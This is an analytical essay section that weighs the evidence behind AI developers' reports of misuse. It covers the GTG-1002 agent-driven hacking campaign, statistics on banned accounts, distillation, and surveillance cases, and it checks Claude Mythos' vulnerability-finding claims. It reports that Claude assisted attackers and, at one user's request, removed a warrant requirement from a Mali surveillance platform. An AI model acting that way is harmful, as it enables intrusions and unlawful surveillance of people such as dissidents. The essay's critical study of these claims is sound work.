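Bell's commentary listed what would strengthen confidence in the report: indicators that independent researchers could analyse, statements from victims, confirmation by a government, validation by other researchers, and more detail on how Anthropic detected the attack. Only the detail on detection has clearly been provided, and it came from Anthropic. Graham explained that one of the company's automated systems for detecting signs of hacking had prompted its staff to investigate.

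Congress publicised the claims but provided no independent support for them. On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, in a letter that describes the campaign "according to" Anthropic's report. The heading of the committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), calls the operation "partially autonomous", which is more cautious than Anthropic's description.

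That caution was missing at the hearing on 17 December, where Magaziner said that China had just launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country" and cited it as a reason not to sell advanced chips to China. Graham's written statement had referred to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of the companies may well be American, but Anthropic has not said so. Lee went further in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the training organisation SANS, and wrote of approximately 30 US targets. The opening of CyberScoop's November article made a different mistake, giving 30 or more as the number of organisations breached rather than targeted.

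Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president, told the same hearing that Google had found malware that used AI models to write or disguise its own code during attacks. This was evidence that attackers were adopting AI, but not about GTG-1002, which Hansen mentioned only as "the attack described by Anthropic". No government agency appears to have published evidence of its own about the campaign. MITRE, an American non-profit, has added the campaign to a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

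### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

Ten months after the first report, Anthropic wrote that the way GTG-1002 operated "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". It described state spies, criminals and politically motivated individuals who had used AI agents to search networks, break in and steal data. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

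The claim is broad, but one suitable case in each class of attacker would make it true, and Anthropic had chosen its most notable cases. It therefore shows that many kinds of attacker can work this way, but not how many attackers do. Outsiders can check one part of the claim by downloading and examining PentAGI, a publicly available program that Anthropic names and that reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself. Because such programs exist, a framework like GTG-1002's is no longer a sign of a wealthy or expert attacker.

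In November 2025, Anthropic attributed the original case to a "Chinese state-sponsored group". Its 2026 report calls the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", without mentioning China. Anthropic did not explain the change. The new wording may reflect doubt about the attribution, or only a more careful house style, since the report also calls other state groups "suspected".

This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, which weakens the argument that an AI developer cannot publish them safely. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that security experts largely applauded. In the article, David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warns that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone rewards or requires it. But Martin notes that Anthropic still gave no overall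 figures for how much misuse it was detecting.

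## What AI developers' counts of banned accounts measure

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the closest Anthropic has come to publishing overall figures on misuse. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The three researchers, all Anthropic employees, conclude that more attackers are using AI and that what they do with it carries more risk. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches.

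### How an account gets its score

Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues then kept only those with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. They do not say how many banned accounts they left out. The requirement probably favours serious cases, because someone who spends weeks inside a company's network leaves far more to classify than someone who asks for one password-stealing program and loses access the same day.

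The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how large the actual or potential impact is. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a case still registers when one factor is missing. Their example is a novice who, with no ill intent, happens to produce an attack program that can spread between computers. If this case got invented marks of 0 out of 10 for the user, 8 for the model's contribution and 8 for the impact, multiplying them would give zero, while adding them would give 16 out of 30, or 53 on a scale of 100.

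Addition suits the score's purpose of identifying which cases deserve defenders' attention. But the score does not measure harm done or, as the paper acknowledges, predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone who writes working malware but never releases it can still score highly. A more capable model could also raise the scores of users who make the same requests as before, because it would contribute more. Those higher scores would reflect greater danger but no change in the attackers.

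### How detection alone could produce the rise

Chance is unlikely to explain a shift of nearly 23 percentage points. If the 832 accounts were split evenly between the two halves, random variation would seldom move the share by more than about seven points. Either the attackers changed, or Anthropic caught and kept a different mix of accounts for the study.

An invented example shows how the second could happen. The same numbers of low-risk and high-risk actors are active in both halves, and Anthropic catches half of the high-risk actors in each.

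| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk actors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them caught | 20% | 8% |
| Low-risk actors caught | 200 | 80 |
| High-risk actors | 200 | 200 |
| Share of them caught | 50% | 50% |
| High-risk actors caught | 100 | 100 |
| High-risk share of everyone caught | 33% | 56% |

No user in this example became more dangerous. Investigators may have moved from petty cases to serious ones, or automated systems may have begun banning petty users so quickly that they left too little detail to classify. In the second case, a better safeguard would have made the statistics look worse.

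The high-risk share would also rise if Anthropic caught more of the high-risk actors. Suppose there were 400 of them in each half, and Anthropic caught 25% in the first and 64% in the second, along with 200 low-risk actors each time. The high-risk share would again rise from 33% to 56%, but the total caught would rise from 300 to 456, whereas in the table it falls from 300 to 180. Guru and colleagues do not give the number of accounts in each half, so readers cannot tell which example is closer to what happened. A rising share also cannot support their statement that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

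According to the study, improved detection may have contributed to the increase, but users' requests also changed. Attempts to list the accounts on a system, which usually follow a break-in, became 8.9% more common, and automated theft of data 6.2% more common. Requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12%. This is some evidence of a real change, but the requests typical of petty users would also have become rarer if Anthropic had caught fewer such users. Other results suggest stability. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves, and the later stages of an attack remained a small part of the activity.

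The choice of threshold may also matter. Most accounts scored as low risk in the first half of the year and as medium in the second. If many were close to the boundary, a rise of a few points each could have moved a large number from low to medium. The average score for each half would show how far scores moved, but the only average reported, 46.8, is for the whole year.

Anthropic holds most of the data needed to settle the question. It could publish the number of accounts at each level of risk in each half of the year, including those with too little detail to classify. It could also run one version of its detection system over the whole year's records and ask analysts to score the results without knowing the dates. If the high-risk share still rose, changes in detection could not be the reason. To learn about users the system misses, analysts would have to inspect a random sample of ordinary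 accounts, which would be laborious because misuse is presumably rare. If one account in 10,000 were malicious, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten.

### Accounts, people and rules

Even a complete count of banned accounts can differ from the number of attackers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one person in Bangladesh had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news. Another account, which Anthropic was investigating for virus research, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The largest numbers come from campaigns to copy models. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one such campaign, 18 times as many as Guru and colleagues studied for a whole year. A single campaign of that size could add more bans to a developer's total than all the hackers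 and fraudsters the developer caught.

The number of accounts a company bans also depends on its rules and on how hard it looks for violations. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, used bans and moderation figures as one sign of AI incidents when they tried to find out whether incidents were growing faster than AI use. They warn that "Companies that invest more in detection surface more violations." They also had to discard a large part of OpenAI's 2024 figures, because more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year were removals of old links from a withdrawn feature that had let people find shared chats.

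After that correction, OpenAI's moderation figures still grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025. Daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by about 12%. A reader who saw only the first number would think that misuse had quintupled. The lower rate does not prove that ChatGPT became safer, since OpenAI may have changed how extensively it looked for misuse. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and the co-authors include other insurers and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, all of whom would benefit if AI proved to be an insurable risk. They acknowledge that their index is weak because it mixes harms that happened with harms that a ban prevented.

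### The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's report of September 2026, whose cases it calls notable and novel rather than typical, can be tallied by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Cases | Main victims or targets |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | Dissidents, exiles, minorities, a whole country's phone users, the US Navy |
| Influence operations | 9 | Voters and news audiences on six continents |
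| Distillation | 7 | Anthropic, and customers of the companies accused |
| Cyberattacks | 6 | Governments, companies and their customers, political parties |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | No known victims yet; planned targets in Ukraine and Taiwan |
| Biological misuse | 5 | No known victims |
| Fraud | 1 | At least 25,000 users of fake dating apps |

Fraud makes up one case in 44, while three of the eight case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report are about scams. Scammers may prefer ChatGPT, but the two companies may equally have found similar misuse and chosen different cases to publish.

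Surveillance cases are the largest group. In at least seven of the ten, the targets included dissidents, journalists, exiles, or religious and ethnic minorities. Security firms seldom made attacks on such people the main subject of their reports, as an earlier section showed. In one of Anthropic's cases, a seller of surveillance tools, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, used Claude to sort Iranian social media users by location and political loyalty.

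Anthropic has published cases involving dissidents that security firms left out, probably in large part because the companies see different things. Security firms see attacks on their paying customers, while Anthropic sees the attackers, so its records can include a plan against a Uyghur journalist who owns no security software. If security firms left out dissidents only because such stories do not impress corporate buyers, Anthropic should have left them out too, since it sells to similar buyers. But Anthropic also wants to persuade governments to deny China advanced chips, and accounts of surveillance by authoritarian states support its case, so it may have had its own reason to publish them.

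Although Anthropic can observe attackers directly, its surveillance cases still follow the old pattern of blame. Eight of the ten involve China or Iran, and none involves a Western government agency. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Iran, so anyone using it there is already breaking the rules, which gives investigators an extra reason to look. The nine influence operations are more varied. Only three came from Russia or Iran, and the others include one that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates and one run by a French advertising agency.

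Anthropic can see an operation being planned but often cannot see whether it works. For example, a Turkish company used Claude to build software for managing about a thousand fake accounts in Malaysia. The software displayed millions of views and likes for one official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures. Developers also depend on others to find cases. A tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya. If both companies reported the Kenyan operation, their reports would not be two independent discoveries.

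### Biology, and what a ban was for

The biological cases are the hardest to classify. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and most of the organisms and toxins, and it does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Research on how a virus evades the immune system can lead to a vaccine or to a weapon. In the last two cases, which concern venoms and toxins, Anthropic banned the users for working from countries where it does not offer Claude. A count of bans for biological misuse would therefore either leave out these two cases or include users banned for their location.

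News coverage made Anthropic's safeguards sound more successful than they were. An Associated Press story published by WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, has a headline about blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons. But by Anthropic's account, Claude gave at least some help in all five cases. It drafted a complete grant application for research on relatives of smallpox in about an hour, and the work on toxins went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic says its filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. These admissions go against Anthropic's interest, but they also support its proposal to offer advanced biological abilities only to approved users.

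Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is close to a denominator, so it gives readers a better sense of proportion than the five cases do, although Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 it considered worrying. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that AI companies are in an uncomfortable position because people expect them to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

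### Distillation as a threat

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. It attributes the largest campaign, of 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. Much of the effort went into extracting Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, which are especially useful for training.

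The security argument, that a copy may lack the original's safeguards, matters more if dangerous abilities are easy to copy. Anthropic says it found in experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no details. If the finding is right, a company that copies only Claude's programming skills may also get a model that is better at designing attacks. If the company releases that model openly, anyone can use it.

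Some of the alleged conduct harmed other people directly. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One user had sent working passwords for a Russian government database, and another had sent surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. These customers have a grievance even if the copying itself was acceptable.

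Anthropic also has a large commercial interest in the subject. A rival that learns from Claude avoids much of the cost of developing a model and can charge less. The report's warning that Chinese companies mishandle data gives customers a reason to avoid those rivals, and Anthropic was preparing for a public share sale when it published the report. However, the report also discloses that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning succeeded, which is awkward for Anthropic.

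Listing distillation with bioweapons and cyberattacks can obscure how different they are. Distillation consists of asking a model a great many questions and keeping the answers, but The News International described the campaign against OpenAI as "a huge attack on the chatbot". Distillation accounts for more of the 44 cases than biology and fraud together. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges over about three months to Moonshot and 12.1 million over 14 days to DeepSeek. Although Moonshot's total is larger, DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. Neither total measures how much the resulting models improved.

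American agencies support the general accusation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation in the same week. Their statement adds evidence only if they knew more than American developers had told them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the Chinese government rejected the accusations, but that denial is weak evidence too. No independent researcher seems to have tested Anthropic's claims in detail. AI developers also face complaints about their own use of other people's work. The Toronto Star, for instance, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and a publisher in that position may see little difference between distillation and what it accuses OpenAI of doing.

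Outside researchers could test part of the security argument, because several of the accused companies release open-weight models. They could measure how readily those models help with dangerous requests. If the models help readily, that would confirm that the safeguards are missing, but not that the dangerous abilities came from Claude.

### What readers can check

Anthropic published indicators of compromise for many of its cases. Those for the dating apps include web domains and the technical names of two apps, which a phone company or a researcher could use to look for them. It published none for weapons, biology or distillation, the areas where it asks readers for the most trust. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days but does not give the dates, which would have let customers who had kept Kimi's answers check whether they looked like Claude's.

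The cases OpenAI chooses to report can also coincide with its interests. In June 2026 it reported on accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write social media comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices (OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*). OpenAI depends on such data centres. It described the debate as legitimate, but readers could easily conclude that the complaint was Chinese propaganda. The report doesn't give the total number of such comments, most of which may have come from ordinary Americans worried about their bills. The operation "achieved basically nothing", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*.

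In another case, OpenAI examined a sample of 36 articles on the website of the International Burke Institute, which a group of Russian ChatGPT users had been promoting, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Anyone can repeat this check by searching for the articles. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* notes that OpenAI's models had not generated the website's content. Together, these findings show that the institute was deceptive and that AI played a limited part in the deception.

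Google and Microsoft sell both AI models and security products, so unlike Anthropic or an ordinary security firm, they can potentially see both an attacker's requests to a model and the victim's infected computer. Microsoft's report on the hotel Wi-Fi break-ins, mentioned earlier, describes what happened to the victims in a case where Anthropic saw the attackers' activity. Google has also published a tracker of distillation campaigns, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stand to lose if their models are copied, so their agreement about distillation is weaker evidence.

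### Misuse that leaves no account to ban

Safeguards on one model can push misuse towards another. When Claude refused requests from a platform serving virus researchers, the platform's developers rerouted them to more permissive models. Zhipu, one of the companies accused of distillation, reportedly gave up on Anthropic's Fable because of its safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and its 2026 report of the same name also describe attackers combining several models. Each developer then has only part of the record, and its bans may fall only because attackers have moved to other developers' models.

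If people switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer has a record of what they do with it. Anthropic learned of a few such cases only because the same people also used Claude. A Chinese defence researcher had connected software for suppressing air defences to a model on an internal network, and Russian freelancers were putting a small language model on board attack drones. People who use only local models never appear in developers' reports, so these cases do not reveal how many such people there are.

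This gap can mislead readers in either direction. Reports full of Claude and ChatGPT cases may make open-weight models look safer than they are, because nobody monitors their use. Developers of closed models benefit if the public regards open-weight models as dangerous, but their records cannot show how dangerous those models are. Evidence of that danger has to come from other sources, such as malware like PromptLock or criminals' leaked messages.

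In the clearest example, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a step that required a warrant before the system compiled a file on a phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models, so the ban did not stop it. The case adds one ban to Anthropic's count, and Anthropic cannot tell how many files the platform has compiled since.

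## Claude Mythos and the count of software flaws it found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too capable at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

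Outsiders could eventually check this claim better than they could check Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, because anyone can read open-source code and see whether a flaw is there. But Anthropic could not safely describe most of the flaws until someone had repaired them, so at first the public had only a few examples and a total count.

### The announcement as a product claim

Anthropic could hardly warn people about Mythos without praising it. If a model finds flaws better than all but the most skilled people, the ability that should worry a hospital also gives a software company reason to buy access. In its announcement, Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell protection against attacks.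 In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that many journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically.

Holding back a product costs sales, which makes the warning more credible than a statement alone. But the cost was smaller than it seemed in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, a public model of the same class, followed on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. *Behold Mythos!* gives Fable 5's price as $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half that of Mythos Preview.

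The warning could still have been true despite the quick release. A week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands questions about cybersecurity to an older model. This largely avoided the need for precision and let Anthropic sell most of what Mythos could do while still restricting the part it had warned about.

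### What Mythos could do

An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to make the software do something it should not. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a leap forward in finding flaws and writing exploits, and the evidence is stronger for exploits.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran two kinds of test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the first, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

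The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. In May it tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts, up from three, though with so few attempts chance could explain the rise. The newer version also finished a harder simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts (both results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Institute has nothing to sell, but it could run these tests only because Anthropic gave it access.

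The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of hacking ability, most of which measure exploits. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic had supported the development of two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and developed a third with partners. Anthropic was not involved in the fourth, the British simulations, and they also show a jump, so a real advance in exploits is hard to doubt.

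Epoch AI is less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and companies that search much harder will find more with any good tool. Mozilla's experience is closer to a direct comparison. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic, which reports these figures, does not say whether Mozilla put in the same effort both times. A fair test would give both models the same code and budget.

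### Whether other models could do the same

Restricting Mythos protects the public only if attackers cannot do much the same with other models. Within weeks, the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed about 22 of the test's 32 steps on average, as Mythos had. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos, and that the version the partners received was much better at exploits. Mythos had a lead, but in June Anthropic expected many other developers to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

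Two security companies tested older and cheaper models on the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes the experiments of AISLE, a company Fort founded, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. AISLE isolated the relevant code, explained its role and asked each model to look for security problems. All eight models found the main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens. Most of the models failed on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, though one small open-weight model explained it in full.

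Giving a model the relevant code makes the task much easier. Mythos had to decide where to look in a large body of software, whereas the models AISLE tested only had to examine a passage AISLE already knew was flawed. Fort acknowledges this and writes that the experiments do not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

After publication, an outsider, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability when Brower gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one of the six models was right every time. Such a report was thus only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present, the same weak likelihood ratio as in the invented example of the eager security firm. If one passage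 in 100 were flawed, a report would raise the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 1.5%.

AISLE published this result even though it weakens the headline finding. Fort argues that the result shows why the system around the model matters so much, and AISLE sells such a system.

Vidoc Security set a harder test. For Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company chose the files to examine but let the model divide each file into sections and assign a separate agent to each one. Each model had three attempts at each case:

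| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in all 3 | Found in all 3 |
| Botan | Found in all 3 | Found in all 3 |
| OpenBSD | Found in all 3 | Not found |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL | Partial | Partial |

The title overstates the results in the table, since neither model fully reproduced the last two cases. Vidoc also did not try to reproduce Anthropic's full exploit for FreeBSD. Vidoc reports which known flaws the agents found but not how many false alarms they raised in other sections, so its results are of little use for estimating how much checking a real user would have to do. Still, each file cost less than $30 to scan, and public models found several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to illustrate the danger.

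The Decoder calls these two "independent replication efforts". They were independent of Anthropic, but both companies gain if customers believe a good security system matters more than access to Mythos. Vidoc's article ends by recommending its own product, and its sales page advertises the replication in a banner. AISLE has since said, in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*, that it has matched Mythos at finding new flaws and has found some in code that Mythos had already scanned.

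Their commercial interests gave AISLE and Vidoc a reason to test a claim that Anthropic's partners had little reason to challenge. But AISLE, Vidoc and Anthropic all gain if customers believe that AI has made hidden flaws an urgent problem, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence.

### From candidate to repair

On 22 May Anthropic published an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, but the update gave few details of them. It gave more detail about open-source software, where Anthropic had used Mythos to scan over 1,000 projects. The scans produced 23,019 candidates, which are possible flaws the model flagged, counted before any person had checked them.

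Mythos rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms that Anthropic had engaged, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical in severity.

By Anthropic's count, it had "disclosed" 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and maintainers, the often volunteer people who look after each project, had patched (repaired) 97 of them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied these figures to a public mailing list the next day and pointed out that "disclosed" meant reported to maintainers, not made public. The figures cover flaws of every severity, so dividing the 97 patches by the 1,094 confirmed serious flaws would not give a valid repair rate. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws,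 of which maintainers had patched 75, or 14%.

Most of the reports had not gone through the assessment that produced the 90.6%. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without it, at the maintainers' request. The other figures have since grown, according to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains:

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
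| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside assessment | 1,129 (71%) | 3,225 (63%) |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. No outside firm had reviewed the remaining candidates, which numbered more than 31,000. The valid findings include already reported flaws and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that attackers cannot normally reach. The 94.2% is therefore the share of reviewed findings that were real, not the share that were new or useful. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. A patch shows that a maintainer thought the problem worth fixing, but not that users have installed the patch.

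The number of patches can be low even when most of the findings are useful. In May, Anthropic said that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers had more work than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it is too low, because the difficult ones were still unpatched.

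### The estimate of 3,900 serious flaws

Anthropic calculated from the same figures that Mythos was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, even if it found nothing more. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates, which gives about 3,870. It assumed that the 4,450 unassessed candidates were as likely to be serious flaws as the 1,752 that people had assessed.

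The estimate of 3,900 serious flaws may be too high, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, and those checked so far may not be typical of the rest. If only 40% of the rest were real and serious, the total would be about 2,870. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out serious flaws that Mythos rated too low. Neither error would change the general picture much. But Anthropic's count of valid flaws includes some that were already known, so the 3,900 would not all be new discoveries.

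The severity ratings are more doubtful. Soon after the announcement, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and did not know how often Mythos raised false alarms. The evidence on severity at the time was Anthropic's statement that its contractors had agreed with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The results from a larger sample in May were worse. Of the 1,587 valid findings that Mythos had rated serious, the reviewers downgraded 493, or 31%, to medium or low.

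The November dashboard again shows 88% agreement, this time for 1,868 findings. Of the 1,430 that Claude rated serious, the firms downgraded 57 (4%) to medium or low. Claude may have become better at judging severity, but the comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or listed for reporting. Anthropic reports serious flaws first, so findings that the firms downgrade are more likely to be still waiting and therefore missing from the comparison. The firms had confirmed more than three times as many findings as the comparison includes.

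Maintainers judged Claude's severity ratings even more harshly. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% serious and maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic points out that many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude cannot see. Maintainers usually know best how people use their software, though they may also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical.

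### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and has tracked Glasswing since it began. In April VulnCheck found 40 public vulnerability records that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one of the records explicitly mentioned Glasswing. At that point, readers had to take almost all of the thousands of flaws in the announcement on trust.

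Anthropic responded with a public ledger, launched with the May update. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. When it later reveals the description, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text has not changed. This proves that Anthropic had written up the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real.

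For months the ledger was badly out of date. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported only 27 repaired flaws in it, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 with published advisories. By the September audit, Anthropic had updated the ledger to list 202 repaired flaws, but the dashboard above it showed 421. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, which will happen more often the longer findings go unreported.

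Garrity's argument about withdrawn findings is weaker. The ledger contained 245 withdrawn findings and 2 duplicates, more than the 202 repaired ones, and Garrity took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. But most of the 2,736 findings in the ledger were neither repaired nor withdrawn. The 247 make up 9% of the total, about what one would expect from a 91.4% rate even if all of them were false alarms. Some probably were not, because *About this dashboard* (2026) says Anthropic also withdraws a finding when the flaw turns out to be already known, or when it edits the description and so creates a new code. More withdrawals may follow as maintainers work through the rest.

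The same page supports Garrity's general complaint about the data. Anthropic discloses there that in November it lowered three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported, after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings. The earlier totals were therefore probably too high, but the correction runs against Anthropic's interest and is fairly good evidence that it is trying to get the count right.

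VulnCheck promises customers better and faster data on vulnerabilities, and Garrity's articles end by inviting readers to try its product. VulnCheck therefore benefits when a rival source of this data looks unreliable. But readers who had the ledger could repeat most of Garrity's counts, and Garrity accepts that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws.

### One low-severity flaw in curl

The program curl transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos, but the access never came, so someone else ran the scan and sent a report on 6 May. Curl's maintainers compared the report with their own knowledge of the code. Stenberg describes the result on the blog that also contains *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

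The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools.

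If 90.6% of findings were valid everywhere, the chance of at most one valid finding in five would be less than one in 2,000, so something about curl must have been different. It probably had fewer flaws left to find, because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 repairs in the previous eight to ten months. Where few real flaws remain, false alarms make up a larger share of a scanner's reports. The standard for a valid finding also differed. An outside firm might have accepted some of the documented behaviour as a real flaw that the maintainer would not fix, and Anthropic would count that as valid.

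Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that curl is only one project. Mythos's report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg does not sell a security scanner, but admits taking criticism of curl personally and asks companies to pay for its support. Neither interest explains the result, because Stenberg credits other AI tools with finding many more problems in the same code.

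A few weeks later, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication in its next release, a record for the project. The Mythos scan had found one of them. If most of the others were already in the code in early May, the scan missed them. By then, people were reporting possible flaws in curl more than once a day, about twice the 2025 rate, and the reports were better than ever. Stenberg, who was spending almost every working day on these reports, attributes the change to security researchers' use of AI in general.

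## Deepfakes: the threats that detectors were built for and the harm that occurred

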